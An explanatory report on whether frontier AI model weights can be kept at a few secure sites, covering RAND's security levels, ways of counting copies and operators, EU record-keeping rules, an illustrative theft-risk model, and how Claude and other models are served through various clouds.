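# Serving frontier AI models worldwide or keeping their weights at a few sites

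## Model weights, serving and the security levels

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run theirs on large groups of specialised chips in data centres and sell access over the internet. Customers care where those data centres are. A user in Tokyo wants the newest model to start answering immediately, and a nearby data centre helps. A bank in Frankfurt wants the same model but may have to keep its clients' data inside Europe. The simplest way to serve both is to run the model in both places, which requires each place to hold a full copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

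Security researchers would prefer to keep the weights of the most capable models at a few heavily guarded sites. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and each additional data centre adds entrances, staff and network connections to secure. Most of the terms used in this debate come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research institute.

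### Weights, tokens and replicas

Training a model means adjusting its weights repeatedly until it predicts its training data well. The developer then stops changing the weights and puts the model to use, which engineers call inference, or serving. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). It produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a new pass through the weights.

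Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Only 104 billion of them are active at each step, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. But the next token may need different parameters, so a data centre serving the model must keep all the weights accessible to its chips.

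A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has weights totalling 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the files of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, at 958.52 gigabytes. The number of bytes per parameter varies between models. Ling-2.5-1T, which also has a trillion parameters, uses a two-byte format and so comes to roughly 2 TB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 but is only about 1.6 times the size, because it stores its weights at about four bits, or half a byte, each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave its size as 1.56 TB. The big American developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, so open models like these are the best public guide.

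A portable drive can store such a model but cannot run it. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips, and a single chip has room for a few hundred gigabytes at most. Engineers therefore split the weights over a group of chips that work together. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide from the makers of a serving program, specifies at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, and several machines for real traffic. SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T*, a guide to running the model of that name on a rival program, specifies at least two machines. A replica is one running instance of a model, with its full set of weights spread over one group of chips.

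Each replica can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so the operator adds replicas to handle more. In one layout in vLLM's guide, a machine with eight chips processes the incoming prompts, three more such machines generate the answers, and a router distributes the work. Each machine loads the whole model, so this layout keeps four full copies of the weights close together. The guide suggests setting it to handle 24 requests at a time. Other layouts in the guide handle more requests with fewer machines, so these figures don't show how many machines a commercial service needs. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users has to run a large number of replicas, wherever it puts them.

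### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of producing them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those 2024 figures are for models that are now old, and they exclude the training data and the years of research behind the methods. To use the weights, the thief needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and it put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

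A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts because every request passes through its own service. Kimi K3 offers a lawful example of the difference, since anyone may download it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* says that whoever owns the weights sets the usage policies, and that Kimi K3 accepts without resistance many requests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses.

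A developer can change a stolen password but cannot recall stolen model weights, and the thief can easily make more copies. Once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies no longer helps. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights are bulky, which makes copying them easier to notice, and few people need to read them directly.

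How much it matters to secure a model's weights depends on what a thief could get for free. Kimi K3, an open model, performs close to Claude Fable 5, and stealing a model that is only slightly better than an open one gains the thief a few months. RAND's list of factors that should decide how well to protect a model includes whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. The case for strict security is therefore strongest for models well ahead of anything open, and such models may never be released to the public. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and did not plan to release it.

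### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 report, Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from the frontier AI companies. They identified 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. Many are everyday computer crime, such as phishing, guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software. Others are espionage, such as bribing an employee, planting a job candidate or picking up stray signals from hardware. The most extreme are an armed break-in and a military takeover of the building.

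The experts then estimated each type of attacker's chance of succeeding with each attack in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. One of the 38 vectors is exploiting additional, less secure copies of the data. The experts gave amateurs a 20 to 40 per cent chance of doing this and state agencies more than 80 per cent. For bribery, they gave amateurs 20 per cent or less and criminal syndicates 60 to 80 per cent. The scores are rounded averages of the experts' opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers, so they are more useful for ranking dangers than for calculations.

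Most of the attack vectors can each work alone, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. RAND gives the example of a developer that protects its main systems very well but can still lose the weights from a second copy stored elsewhere. The number of sites matters mainly because the model is only as secure as its worst-protected copy.

RAND based its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, on different classes of attacker. A system at each level should stop one class of operation and all weaker ones.

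| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough scale of such an operation | Where the weights may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres, with a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | On servers only, with the same rules for every copy |
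| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | In a small number of centrally managed locations |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | In protected setups, physically separate from the outside world |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | In a completely isolated network, or inside sealed, tamper-proof devices |

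SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often the attacks they guard against occur. RAND estimated that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, so a developer aiming for SL4 is preparing for something states do routinely. RAND also estimated that only a handful of targets ever attract the SL5 kind.

RAND defines the higher security levels less confidently. An SL2 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is only one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks and said explicitly that they were not a standard. The SL5 Task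 Force has since been working to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

Outsiders mostly have to guess where the companies stand on this scale. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and added that nobody states this publicly.

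### Copies, and what seemed possible in 2024

RAND closed its summary with eight urgent recommendations, most of which it thought a company could carry out within about a year. The second is to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, which the frontier companies had not yet fully done in 2024. RAND called centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls. A security team cannot log access to a copy it does not know about, or check who has been in the room with it.

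At SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server if the new copy follows the rules. At SL3, a new full copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. No more than 20 people should be able to make such a copy.

RAND never set a maximum number of locations. Its SL4 allows several protected setups, each of which can be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. For SL5, RAND expected serving customers to require many sealed devices, each with the weights locked inside. Its advice at the upper levels therefore allows many copies if each is protected well enough, but that protection is expensive. SL4 requires guards and digital systems on every route to the weights, and SL5 adds several armed guards and frequent, meticulous inspections of the equipment. A developer that wanted this in 30 cities would have to pay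 for these measures and find trustworthy people in each one.

The limited number of systems holding a model's weights could belong to more than one company. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models outside the company only to Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

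RAND said in 2024 that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that developing and installing the missing measures might take, for example, five years. SL5, the highest security level, was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. The difficulty was serving the model. A developer can disconnect a research copy completely, but a commercial model needs some open connection to receive requests from the public and send back answers.

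RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) revises the 2024 judgement of "not possible", at least for customers who can accept the restrictions. It presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models and argues that proven technology is enough to build them today. The report also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim rests on engineering analysis and not yet on a working site. It recommends such centres for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access make them a poor fit for general use.

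Two proposals would let developers keep selling AI worldwide while holding the strongest weights in only a few places. Under the first, a developer serves its best model to all its customers from a small number of highly secured sites. Under the second, it withholds its best model and offers the public only smaller ones trained on the larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. The smaller models could then run in as many data centres as customers want.

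## What counts as a copy, a site and an operator

A developer that promises to keep only a few copies of its weights could be counting running replicas, stored files, physical sites, operators, or holders of the key that decrypts the weights. For a single service, these counts can range from one to thousands.

### Five ways to count

Counting replicas usually gives the largest number of copies. The weights in a replica's memory are normally in readable form, because the chips have to calculate with them. That memory is erased when the power goes off, so a thief has to get into a machine while it is running or make it write the weights somewhere else.

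Stored files survive a power cut, and operators need them to start new replicas. One site often has several of these files. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describes data centres with layers of storage, from disks inside the machines to large shared systems. It also describes fast memory beside the chips, and this memory also caches model parameters.

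Developers also save checkpoints during training. These are snapshots of the weights that let training resume after a crash, and a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of training sites by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes checkpoints as portable copies of the model and finds that existing security standards don't cover them well enough. A developer that serves a model from three sites may therefore also have its weights at a fourth, where it trained the model.

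A site is one physical facility with its own perimeter and staff. Cloud companies usually describe their services by region, and a region usually contains several data centres, so "thirty regions" may mean far more than thirty buildings.

Operators control the machines. One operator can run dozens of sites, and a developer can use several operators at once. An operator's administrators often work remotely, so a thief who takes over an administrator's account may not need to visit a site.

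Key holders are the people and organisations able to decrypt the stored files. In a well-run system, the number of key holders is the smallest of the five numbers. An encrypted file is useless without the key, and anyone who controls the key store can decrypt any of the stored files.

### Four hard cases

The counts come apart in arrangements that a developer might plausibly use.

| Case | Replicas | Stored files | Sites | Operators | Key holders |
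|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand replicas in one building | 10,000 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| An encrypted file in thirty regions, with the key in one | None in the other regions until they start serving | 30 or more | 30 or more | 1 or more | 1 |
| One site that another company runs | Any number | 1 or more | 1 | 1, but not the developer | The developer, the host or both |
| A sealed server at each of 1,000 customers | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | None outside the developer, if the seals hold |

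A burglar faces one fence and one set of guards even if the building holds ten thousand replicas, but the number of replicas still has some effect. At eight chips each, the minimum for Kimi K3, ten thousand replicas take 80,000 chips. Parts fail every day, technicians go in to replace them, and someone has to make sure that no discarded disk still has the weights on it. The building also sends out far more legitimate traffic than one with only a few replicas, which matters for any cap on outgoing data.

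For the encrypted file, the answer depends on how the thirty regions use it. If they only store it as a backup, a thief who steals it from any of them can't read it, and the main concern is the location that holds the key. But a region that serves users has to decrypt the weights, so its machines need a working key. If all thirty serve users, the developer has readable weights in thirty regions, even if it manages the key from one. A thief who stole the encrypted file earlier can also keep it and wait for the key to leak.

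When model weights are kept at a single site that another company controls, the host's administrators, suppliers and government may all have some way of reaching them, a risk that counting sites doesn't capture. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, ranks weaknesses where several vendors and providers share responsibility for defence among the most urgent to fix. Security specialists disagree about how far technical measures can keep a host's own staff out.

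The customer's server is the hardest to classify. RAND's five deployment settings in 2024 included this one, in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. If the developer ships a sealed machine that decrypts the weights only inside itself, each customer adds a site, possibly an ordinary server room, and can examine the machine in private for months with any tools it likes. A thousand such sites add little risk if the seal is good enough, but a method that opens one machine will probably open the others.

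### What the EU asks developers to record

The European Union has gone some way towards making developers keep count. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), AI companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting of that chapter say in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, that they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

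*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has an appendix on protecting "unreleased model parameters". Its first objective is to account for all stored copies, which signatories do by keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". The glossary does not define "unreleased", but the security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. The natural reading therefore includes models that customers can use but not download.

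Of the five counts, the registry covers stored files and the places that have them. It probably leaves out running replicas, since the appendix deals separately with weights in use. Signatories decrypt the weights only into non-persistent memory, store encryption keys on a dedicated security chip, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". The Code sets no maximum for copies, sites or operators, but it has signatories limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. They also check at least every six months who and what has access.

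A company can avoid the registry in two ways. It can use a different measure that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office. It is also exempt from the whole security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. As open models improve, this exemption covers more of the models companies sell.

The Code's minimum list of attackers includes insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That is roughly the attacker in RAND's SL3. Signatories decide which other attackers they expect, possibly including states, and add them to the list.

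Outsiders will learn little from the registry, though regulators may learn more. A signatory describes its security measures to the AI Office and can remove sensitive details from the summary it publishes. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

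### What each route to theft grows with

A registry of locations helps most against thieves who have to go to one, and many don't. The table groups the main theft routes by which number, such as copies, sites or operators, gives thieves more opportunities as it grows.

| Route to the weights | Grows with |
|---|---|
| Burglary, armed attack, picking up stray signals from nearby | Sites |
| Bribing guards or technicians, or getting a spy hired as one | Sites, and the number of staff at each |
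| A court order or seizure by the local government | Countries with a site |
| The host company's administrators, suppliers or home government | Operators |
| A compromised employee at the developer, a breach of the key store, a malicious software update | None of these: one success may reach every site |
| A flaw or back door in the chips | None of these, if every site uses the same chips |
| Reconstructing or imitating the model from its answers | Customers and their requests |

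Legal compulsion is a reason to count countries as well as sites. Ten sites expose the weights to one local government if they are all in the same country, and to ten if each is in a different one. RAND largely assumed that the thief was a foreign state working in secret. It warned that organisations will find their weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets within their own borders.

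A supply-chain attack can threaten one site or many. IAPS describes attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. A doctored cable in one delivery threatens one building, while a back door that a chipmaker unknowingly ships to all its customers threatens every site that uses the chips. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI data centres depend on relatively few suppliers of specialised hardware, so two rival cloud companies on different continents may have the same weakness.

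The same think tank calls the systems that administrators use to control machines a "blast radius multiplier", because an intruder there can spread across a whole cluster. Whether the intruder can easily reach other sites depends on how the operator has arranged these systems. If one system manages thirty sites, they all share the risk of its failure, and closing 27 of them would do little to reduce that risk. If each site has its own system, the intruder has to start again at the next site.

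A theft may also take several steps, some local to one site and some shared between sites. Someone who steals an encrypted disk still needs the key. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of thirty sites has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing such a disk, and that a thief with a disk has a 5 per cent chance of also getting the key. The chance of losing at least one disk in a year is about 26 per cent, but the chance of losing readable weights this way is about 1 per cent. Encryption protects much less against a thief who can read the memory of a running replica.

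Nobody has good figures for how likely these routes are. RAND's experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary computer intrusions but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human spies. Much of the danger that grows with the number of sites comes from those last three.

### A simple model of the risk

A small formula shows what the argument over sites depends on. Let q be the chance in a given year that someone steals the weights by a shared route, one that works however many sites there are. Let p be the chance that someone steals them by a route particular to one site, and N the number of sites. The developer gets through the year safely only if the shared routes fail, with probability 1 − q, and every site holds out, with probability (1 − p)^N if the sites are independent. So:

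chance of loss = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^N

The inputs below are invented, and no study supports them as estimates. The shared risk q is 5 per cent throughout.

| Number of sites | Chance of loss if p = 1% | Chance of loss if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 30 | 30% | 8% |
| 100 | 65% | 14% |

If each site carries a 1 per cent risk, going from thirty sites to three cuts the yearly chance of loss from about 30 per cent to 8 per cent. If each carries only a 0.1 per cent risk, the same closures cut it from about 8 per cent to 5 per cent. Closing sites cannot bring the chance below the 5 per cent risk that all sites share.

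When the probabilities are small, the total risk is close to q plus N times p. The local risk outweighs the shared risk once the number of sites passes q divided by p, which is five sites in the first column and fifty in the second. The table also shows that three sites at 1 per cent are about as safe as thirty at 0.1 per cent. In this model, closing nine sites in ten has the same effect as cutting the risk of theft at every site to a tenth.

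A developer may need to protect a model for several years, so small differences in yearly risk add up. If nothing changes from year to year, a 30 per cent yearly risk becomes 83 per cent over five years, and an 8 per cent yearly risk becomes about a third.

#### Operators as a separate risk

The formula treats all sites as if one company ran them. Suppose instead that four operators run the thirty sites, that each operator has a 2 per cent risk of a company-wide breach, and that p is 0.1 per cent. The chance of loss is then 15 per cent. Cutting each operator back to one site lowers it to about 13 per cent, while keeping all thirty sites but moving them to one operator lowers it to about 10 per cent. With these numbers, dropping three operators reduces the risk more than closing 26 sites.

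#### Correlation between sites

Real sites are not independent, because they often have the same locks, software and procedures, and whatever defeats one may defeat the rest. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw accounts for the whole 1 per cent at every site, so either all the sites fail or none does. The total risk is then about 6 per cent for any number of sites, and closing some of them does not reduce it. In practice, part of the risk counted in p belongs in q. The more alike the sites are, the weaker the case for closing some of them, although the developer can also fix a shared flaw at every site at once.

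#### Where the attackers go

The formula also assumes that p stays the same when sites close, meaning that thieves give up if the site they were targeting closes. This is reasonable for a technician who steals because of a grudge, since the technician would no longer work there, but less so for a spy agency that wants a particular model.

Suppose attackers make thirty attempts a year in total, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. Their chance of succeeding at least once is 26 per cent, whether they try thirty sites once each or three sites ten times each. In that case, closing sites helps only if the remaining ones are harder to enter. RAND made a related point about its experts' scores for single operations, noting that more attempts make it more likely that one succeeds.

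#### Unequal sites

An average risk per site can hide one much weaker site. If 29 sites each have a 0.1 per cent risk and one has a 10 per cent risk, again with a shared risk of 5 per cent, the chance of loss is 17 per cent. Closing the weak site alone cuts this to 8 per cent, and closing another 26 cuts it only to 5 per cent. The weak site matters even more if a determined attacker can choose a target.

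Geography may produce such differences. IAPS expects limits on energy and permits to lead companies to build many AI data centres outside the West, and thinks those sites will be especially vulnerable. So a rule about which sites may hold the weights could protect the weights more than a rule about the number of sites.

#### A fixed security budget

A developer with a fixed security budget can guard three sites much better than thirty. If ten times the money per site made each site ten times safer, going from thirty sites with a 1 per cent risk each to three with a 0.1 per cent risk each would cut the total risk from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. Almost all the remaining risk would be shared by all the sites, so the developer might then do better to spend some of the money on its key store and on vetting its employees.

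Actual returns are probably smaller. A tenth guard adds less than the first, and some protections, perhaps including secure servers, cost a lot to design but little to repeat. The budget argument is strongest for guards, inspections and trustworthy local staff, which a company has to pay for separately at each site.

### The argument for few sites, step by step

The case for keeping a model's weights at a few sites needs five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

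1. **Theft would do serious harm that the developer could not reverse.** This depends on how far the model is ahead of anything a thief could download for free, and on how much of its ability a rival could copy from its answers.
2. **A large part of the risk arises separately at each site or operator.** Facts about where frontier models run, and on whose machines, give the number of sites and operators. Evidence on confidential computing, on hosts' access to the weights and on limits to outgoing data shows how low the risk at each one can go.
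3. **Closing sites removes risk and does not just move it to the sites that remain.** Designs for highly secured data centres bear on this, and so does the way limits on outgoing data work when each site has to handle more traffic.
4. **A few sites can serve the customers.** Delay, data residency rules, outages and the supply of chips and electricity decide this.
5. **No cheaper measure would cut the risk as much.** The main alternatives are better protection at many sites, and selling only smaller distilled models.

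Someone can accept that theft would be disastrous and still oppose keeping the weights at a few sites, for instance because a bank in Frankfurt may not be able to send its data to Virginia. An argument for few sites also doesn't establish how many there should be. With the invented figures of 5 per cent for the shared risk and 1 per cent for each site, going from thirty sites to ten would lower the yearly chance of loss from 30 to 14 per cent. That is about 70 per cent of the reduction from going down to three, and ten sites could include several in Europe and Asia.

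## Where frontier models run today and who operates the machines

How much a developer could gain by cutting back to a few sites depends on how many sites and operators it uses now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish lists of the buildings that hold their weights, but their instructions for customers list the company running each service and the areas where customers can have their requests processed. This is enough to count the operators fairly well, but it gives only a minimum number of sites.

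### Six routes to Claude

Anthropic sells its Claude models through its own service and through the three big American clouds, two of which offer them in two versions. The table shows which company runs the inference software for each option and where a customer can require inference to run.

| Route | Who runs inference | Where customers can confine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | United States |
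| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | United States |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Areas within the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | United States |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | United States or European Union; single regions for older models |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not on Anthropic's list of partner-operated platforms; some deployments run on Azure | United States |

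Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock look alike to customers, who sign in with an AWS account and pay an AWS bill for either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic runs the inference software for the first, while AWS runs it for Bedrock. New models usually reach Claude Platform on AWS on launch day, and Bedrock follows its own schedule. The two products and Anthropic's own service draw on separate pools of capacity, so the same model may be running under three arrangements at once, possibly in the same region.

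Anthropic may run Claude Platform on AWS outside Amazon's cloud for workspaces (a customer's project areas) created before 18 September 2026, but it uses AWS infrastructure for newer ones.

Google Cloud now offers Claude in a similar pair of versions. In the Anthropic-managed version, inference runs on Google Cloud and Google bills the customer, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. In the Google-managed version, Google runs everything. The Anthropic-managed version seems to be very new. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Data residency* described Google Cloud only as partner-operated, while the November edition distinguishes the two versions.

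Microsoft's Foundry is harder to classify because Claude bought through it may or may not run on Microsoft's machines. The November edition of Anthropic's *Data residency* lists Bedrock and the Google-managed version as partner-operated platforms, but not Foundry. It also has a pricing rule for Foundry deployments "hosted on Azure", so other Foundry deployments presumably run elsewhere.

### Who owns the machines, and who brings in the money

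The company that runs the inference software may not own the machines. Anthropic's cloud suppliers own the data centres and chips that its models run on, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which draws on the company's share-offering filing. The suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and the smaller companies Nscale and Lambda. The deals cover both research and serving customers, so some suppliers may not hold the weights of a released model. Even where Anthropic runs the serving software itself, another company usually controls the building, the power and the hardware. That may change, since the filing also contains plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

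Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, also shows how much the company depends on selling through partners. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion of the half-year's $16.3 billion in revenue.

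The 48 per cent measures who bills customers. The share of Claude's work that runs on partner-operated software could be much smaller, because customers of Claude Platform on AWS also pay through Amazon's marketplace, although Anthropic runs the service.

Amazon and Google received about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through their clouds in 2025, or roughly $351 million, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article relaying Reuters' account of a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic told investors that the clouds' sales networks gave it a reach that no single organisation could easily replicate. It also warned that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing power. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and all three resell its models, according to Rijo (2026),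 in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. A developer in this position would find it hard to take its weights back from its partners.

### Global, multi-region and single-region endpoints

An endpoint is the web address that a customer's software sends requests to. The choice of endpoint determines where the cloud company may process them.

Suppose a company in Munich uses Claude through Bedrock's global option. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

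1. The company's software sends the request to a nearby AWS region, say Frankfurt, which becomes the source region. AWS checks there that the customer has permission.
2. Bedrock chooses a region to do the work. It can be any supported commercial region in the world, so the request might go to Ohio or Tokyo.
3. Machines in the chosen region run the model and produce the answer.
4. AWS records the request in its Frankfurt logs and charges the Frankfurt price, wherever the work took place.

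Customers can send global requests from more than 20 source regions. AWS also offers a geographic option, which keeps the work within one broad area, such as Europe. The global option costs about 10 per cent less.

For the Claude models it runs itself, Google offers three kinds of endpoint, which Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* compares.

| Endpoint | Where Google may process the request | Price | Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
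|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Any region with free capacity | Standard | Yes |
| Multi-region | Any region in the United States, or any in the European Union | 10 per cent more | Yes |
| Single-region | Only the region the customer names | 10 per cent more | No |

A multi-region endpoint doesn't choose at random. If a customer has recently sent the same long document, Google tries to use the region that still has it in memory, and switches to another one in the same area if that region is busy. Lyall and Li (2026), in *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*, describe this and recommend such endpoints for customers who have to keep their data in the United States or the EU. (Vertex AI is the older name of what Google now calls its Agent Platform.)

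Anthropic's own service has only two settings for where it processes requests. The default, global, lets Anthropic use any geography available to it. The other, US-only, costs 1.1 times the standard price for Claude 4.6 and later models, according to Anthropic. The multiplier also applies to Claude Platform on AWS, to the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud and to Azure-hosted Foundry deployments that keep inference in the United States.

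Confining requests to one area costs customers about a tenth more on every route. Companies set that price while most of their customers remain flexible about location, so it does not measure the cost of serving a model from fewer places. When one customer insists on American machines, the operator can move another customer's requests abroad. It could not do that if everyone's requests had to run at the same three sites.

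### What a list of regions reveals

A region can accept requests without holding any weights. In the Munich example, the Frankfurt region checks the permissions and keeps the logs, which Bedrock could do without any AI chips in Germany.

On Claude Platform on AWS, customers can create a workspace in any of Amazon's commercial regions, and the workspace's web address contains the region's name. But the only settings for where inference runs are global and US-only, so a customer with a Frankfurt workspace cannot keep the processing in Frankfurt. An estimate of the number of sites holding Claude's weights based on these addresses could be wrong by a wide margin.

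A promise about where a model runs is better evidence. If an operator guarantees that a model will run only in a certain region, that region must hold a full set of readable weights whenever the model answers a request. A multi-region endpoint implies at least one such set in its area, and a global endpoint implies at least one somewhere in the world.

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says the company offers regional processing in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia. It also says that customers get the same frontier models with regional deployment, and names Opus 5 among them. If this is literally true, the weights of Opus 5 are in at least those four parts of the world. They may not be in every listed country, because one Asia-Pacific endpoint may cover several countries.

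The documentation supports a lower minimum for Anthropic's newest models, because customers on the Google-managed route can't choose a single region for any model newer than Sonnet 4.6. Google may keep the newer models in fewer regions, or it may have them in many and want the freedom to move requests between them. The endpoint list is consistent with both explanations, which have very different consequences for security.

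The number of buildings is even more uncertain. Lyall and Li say single-region endpoints can switch between zones, which are separate parts of a region, if one fails. Google would need the weights ready in at least two zones to avoid a long interruption, and that usually means more than one data centre. Even the narrowest endpoint may therefore rely on several sites.

Weights may also be stored at sites that can't be identified from endpoints, such as the training site. An operator may keep encrypted weight files in a region where it doesn't yet serve the model, so that it can start quickly when demand rises.

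According to the documentation, Anthropic promises only the United States as a location on the routes it is known to run itself. Customers who need processing in Europe or Japan have to use Bedrock or the Google-managed version. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, move all the inference it runs itself to American sites without breaking a promise about location. Its commitments abroad depend on software that Amazon and Google run, so leaving those countries would largely mean leaving those operators.

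### Separate accounts inside Bedrock

Bedrock serves models from many developers, some of which compete with Amazon and with each other. AWS keeps their models apart with cloud accounts. A cloud account is a set of machines, storage and permissions that outsiders can't use unless its owner lets them.

AWS's guide to data protection in Bedrock, as it stood in 2025, described one model deployment account for each model developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. The developer delivers its model to AWS, which then makes a full copy of the developer's software in the accounts. The developer has no access to the accounts afterwards.

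A request therefore involves three parties with different rights. The customer sends a prompt from its own account and receives an answer, but can't open the deployment account and copy the weights. AWS runs the model in the deployment account. Anthropic has no access to that account, so it can't see the prompts, the answers or Bedrock's logs. AWS's *claude platform* likewise tells customers that AWS processes their data on Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic.

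This design is meant to reassure a bank that Anthropic will not read its documents. It also means that Anthropic gives up direct control of a working copy of the weights. If someone inside AWS misused a deployment account, Anthropic would have to rely on AWS to notice and report it. Separating the accounts doesn't settle whether technical measures can protect the weights from the host itself.

The accounts also give some indication of the number of copies, since each region has its own account for each developer. A model that runs in ten Bedrock regions has to be available in ten separate accounts. But an account doesn't necessarily contain every model, so the number of accounts doesn't show how many places have the newest weights.

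### OpenAI's models and Gemini

Customers have long been able to buy OpenAI's models from either OpenAI or Microsoft. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 2025, it hosts the models it sells in its own Azure environment, separate from services that OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT. Customers can choose a global deployment, a data zone covering the United States or the European Union, or a single region. As with Claude, choosing a single region for an OpenAI model gives the customer evidence that a working copy of the weights runs in that region, in this case on machines that Microsoft controls.

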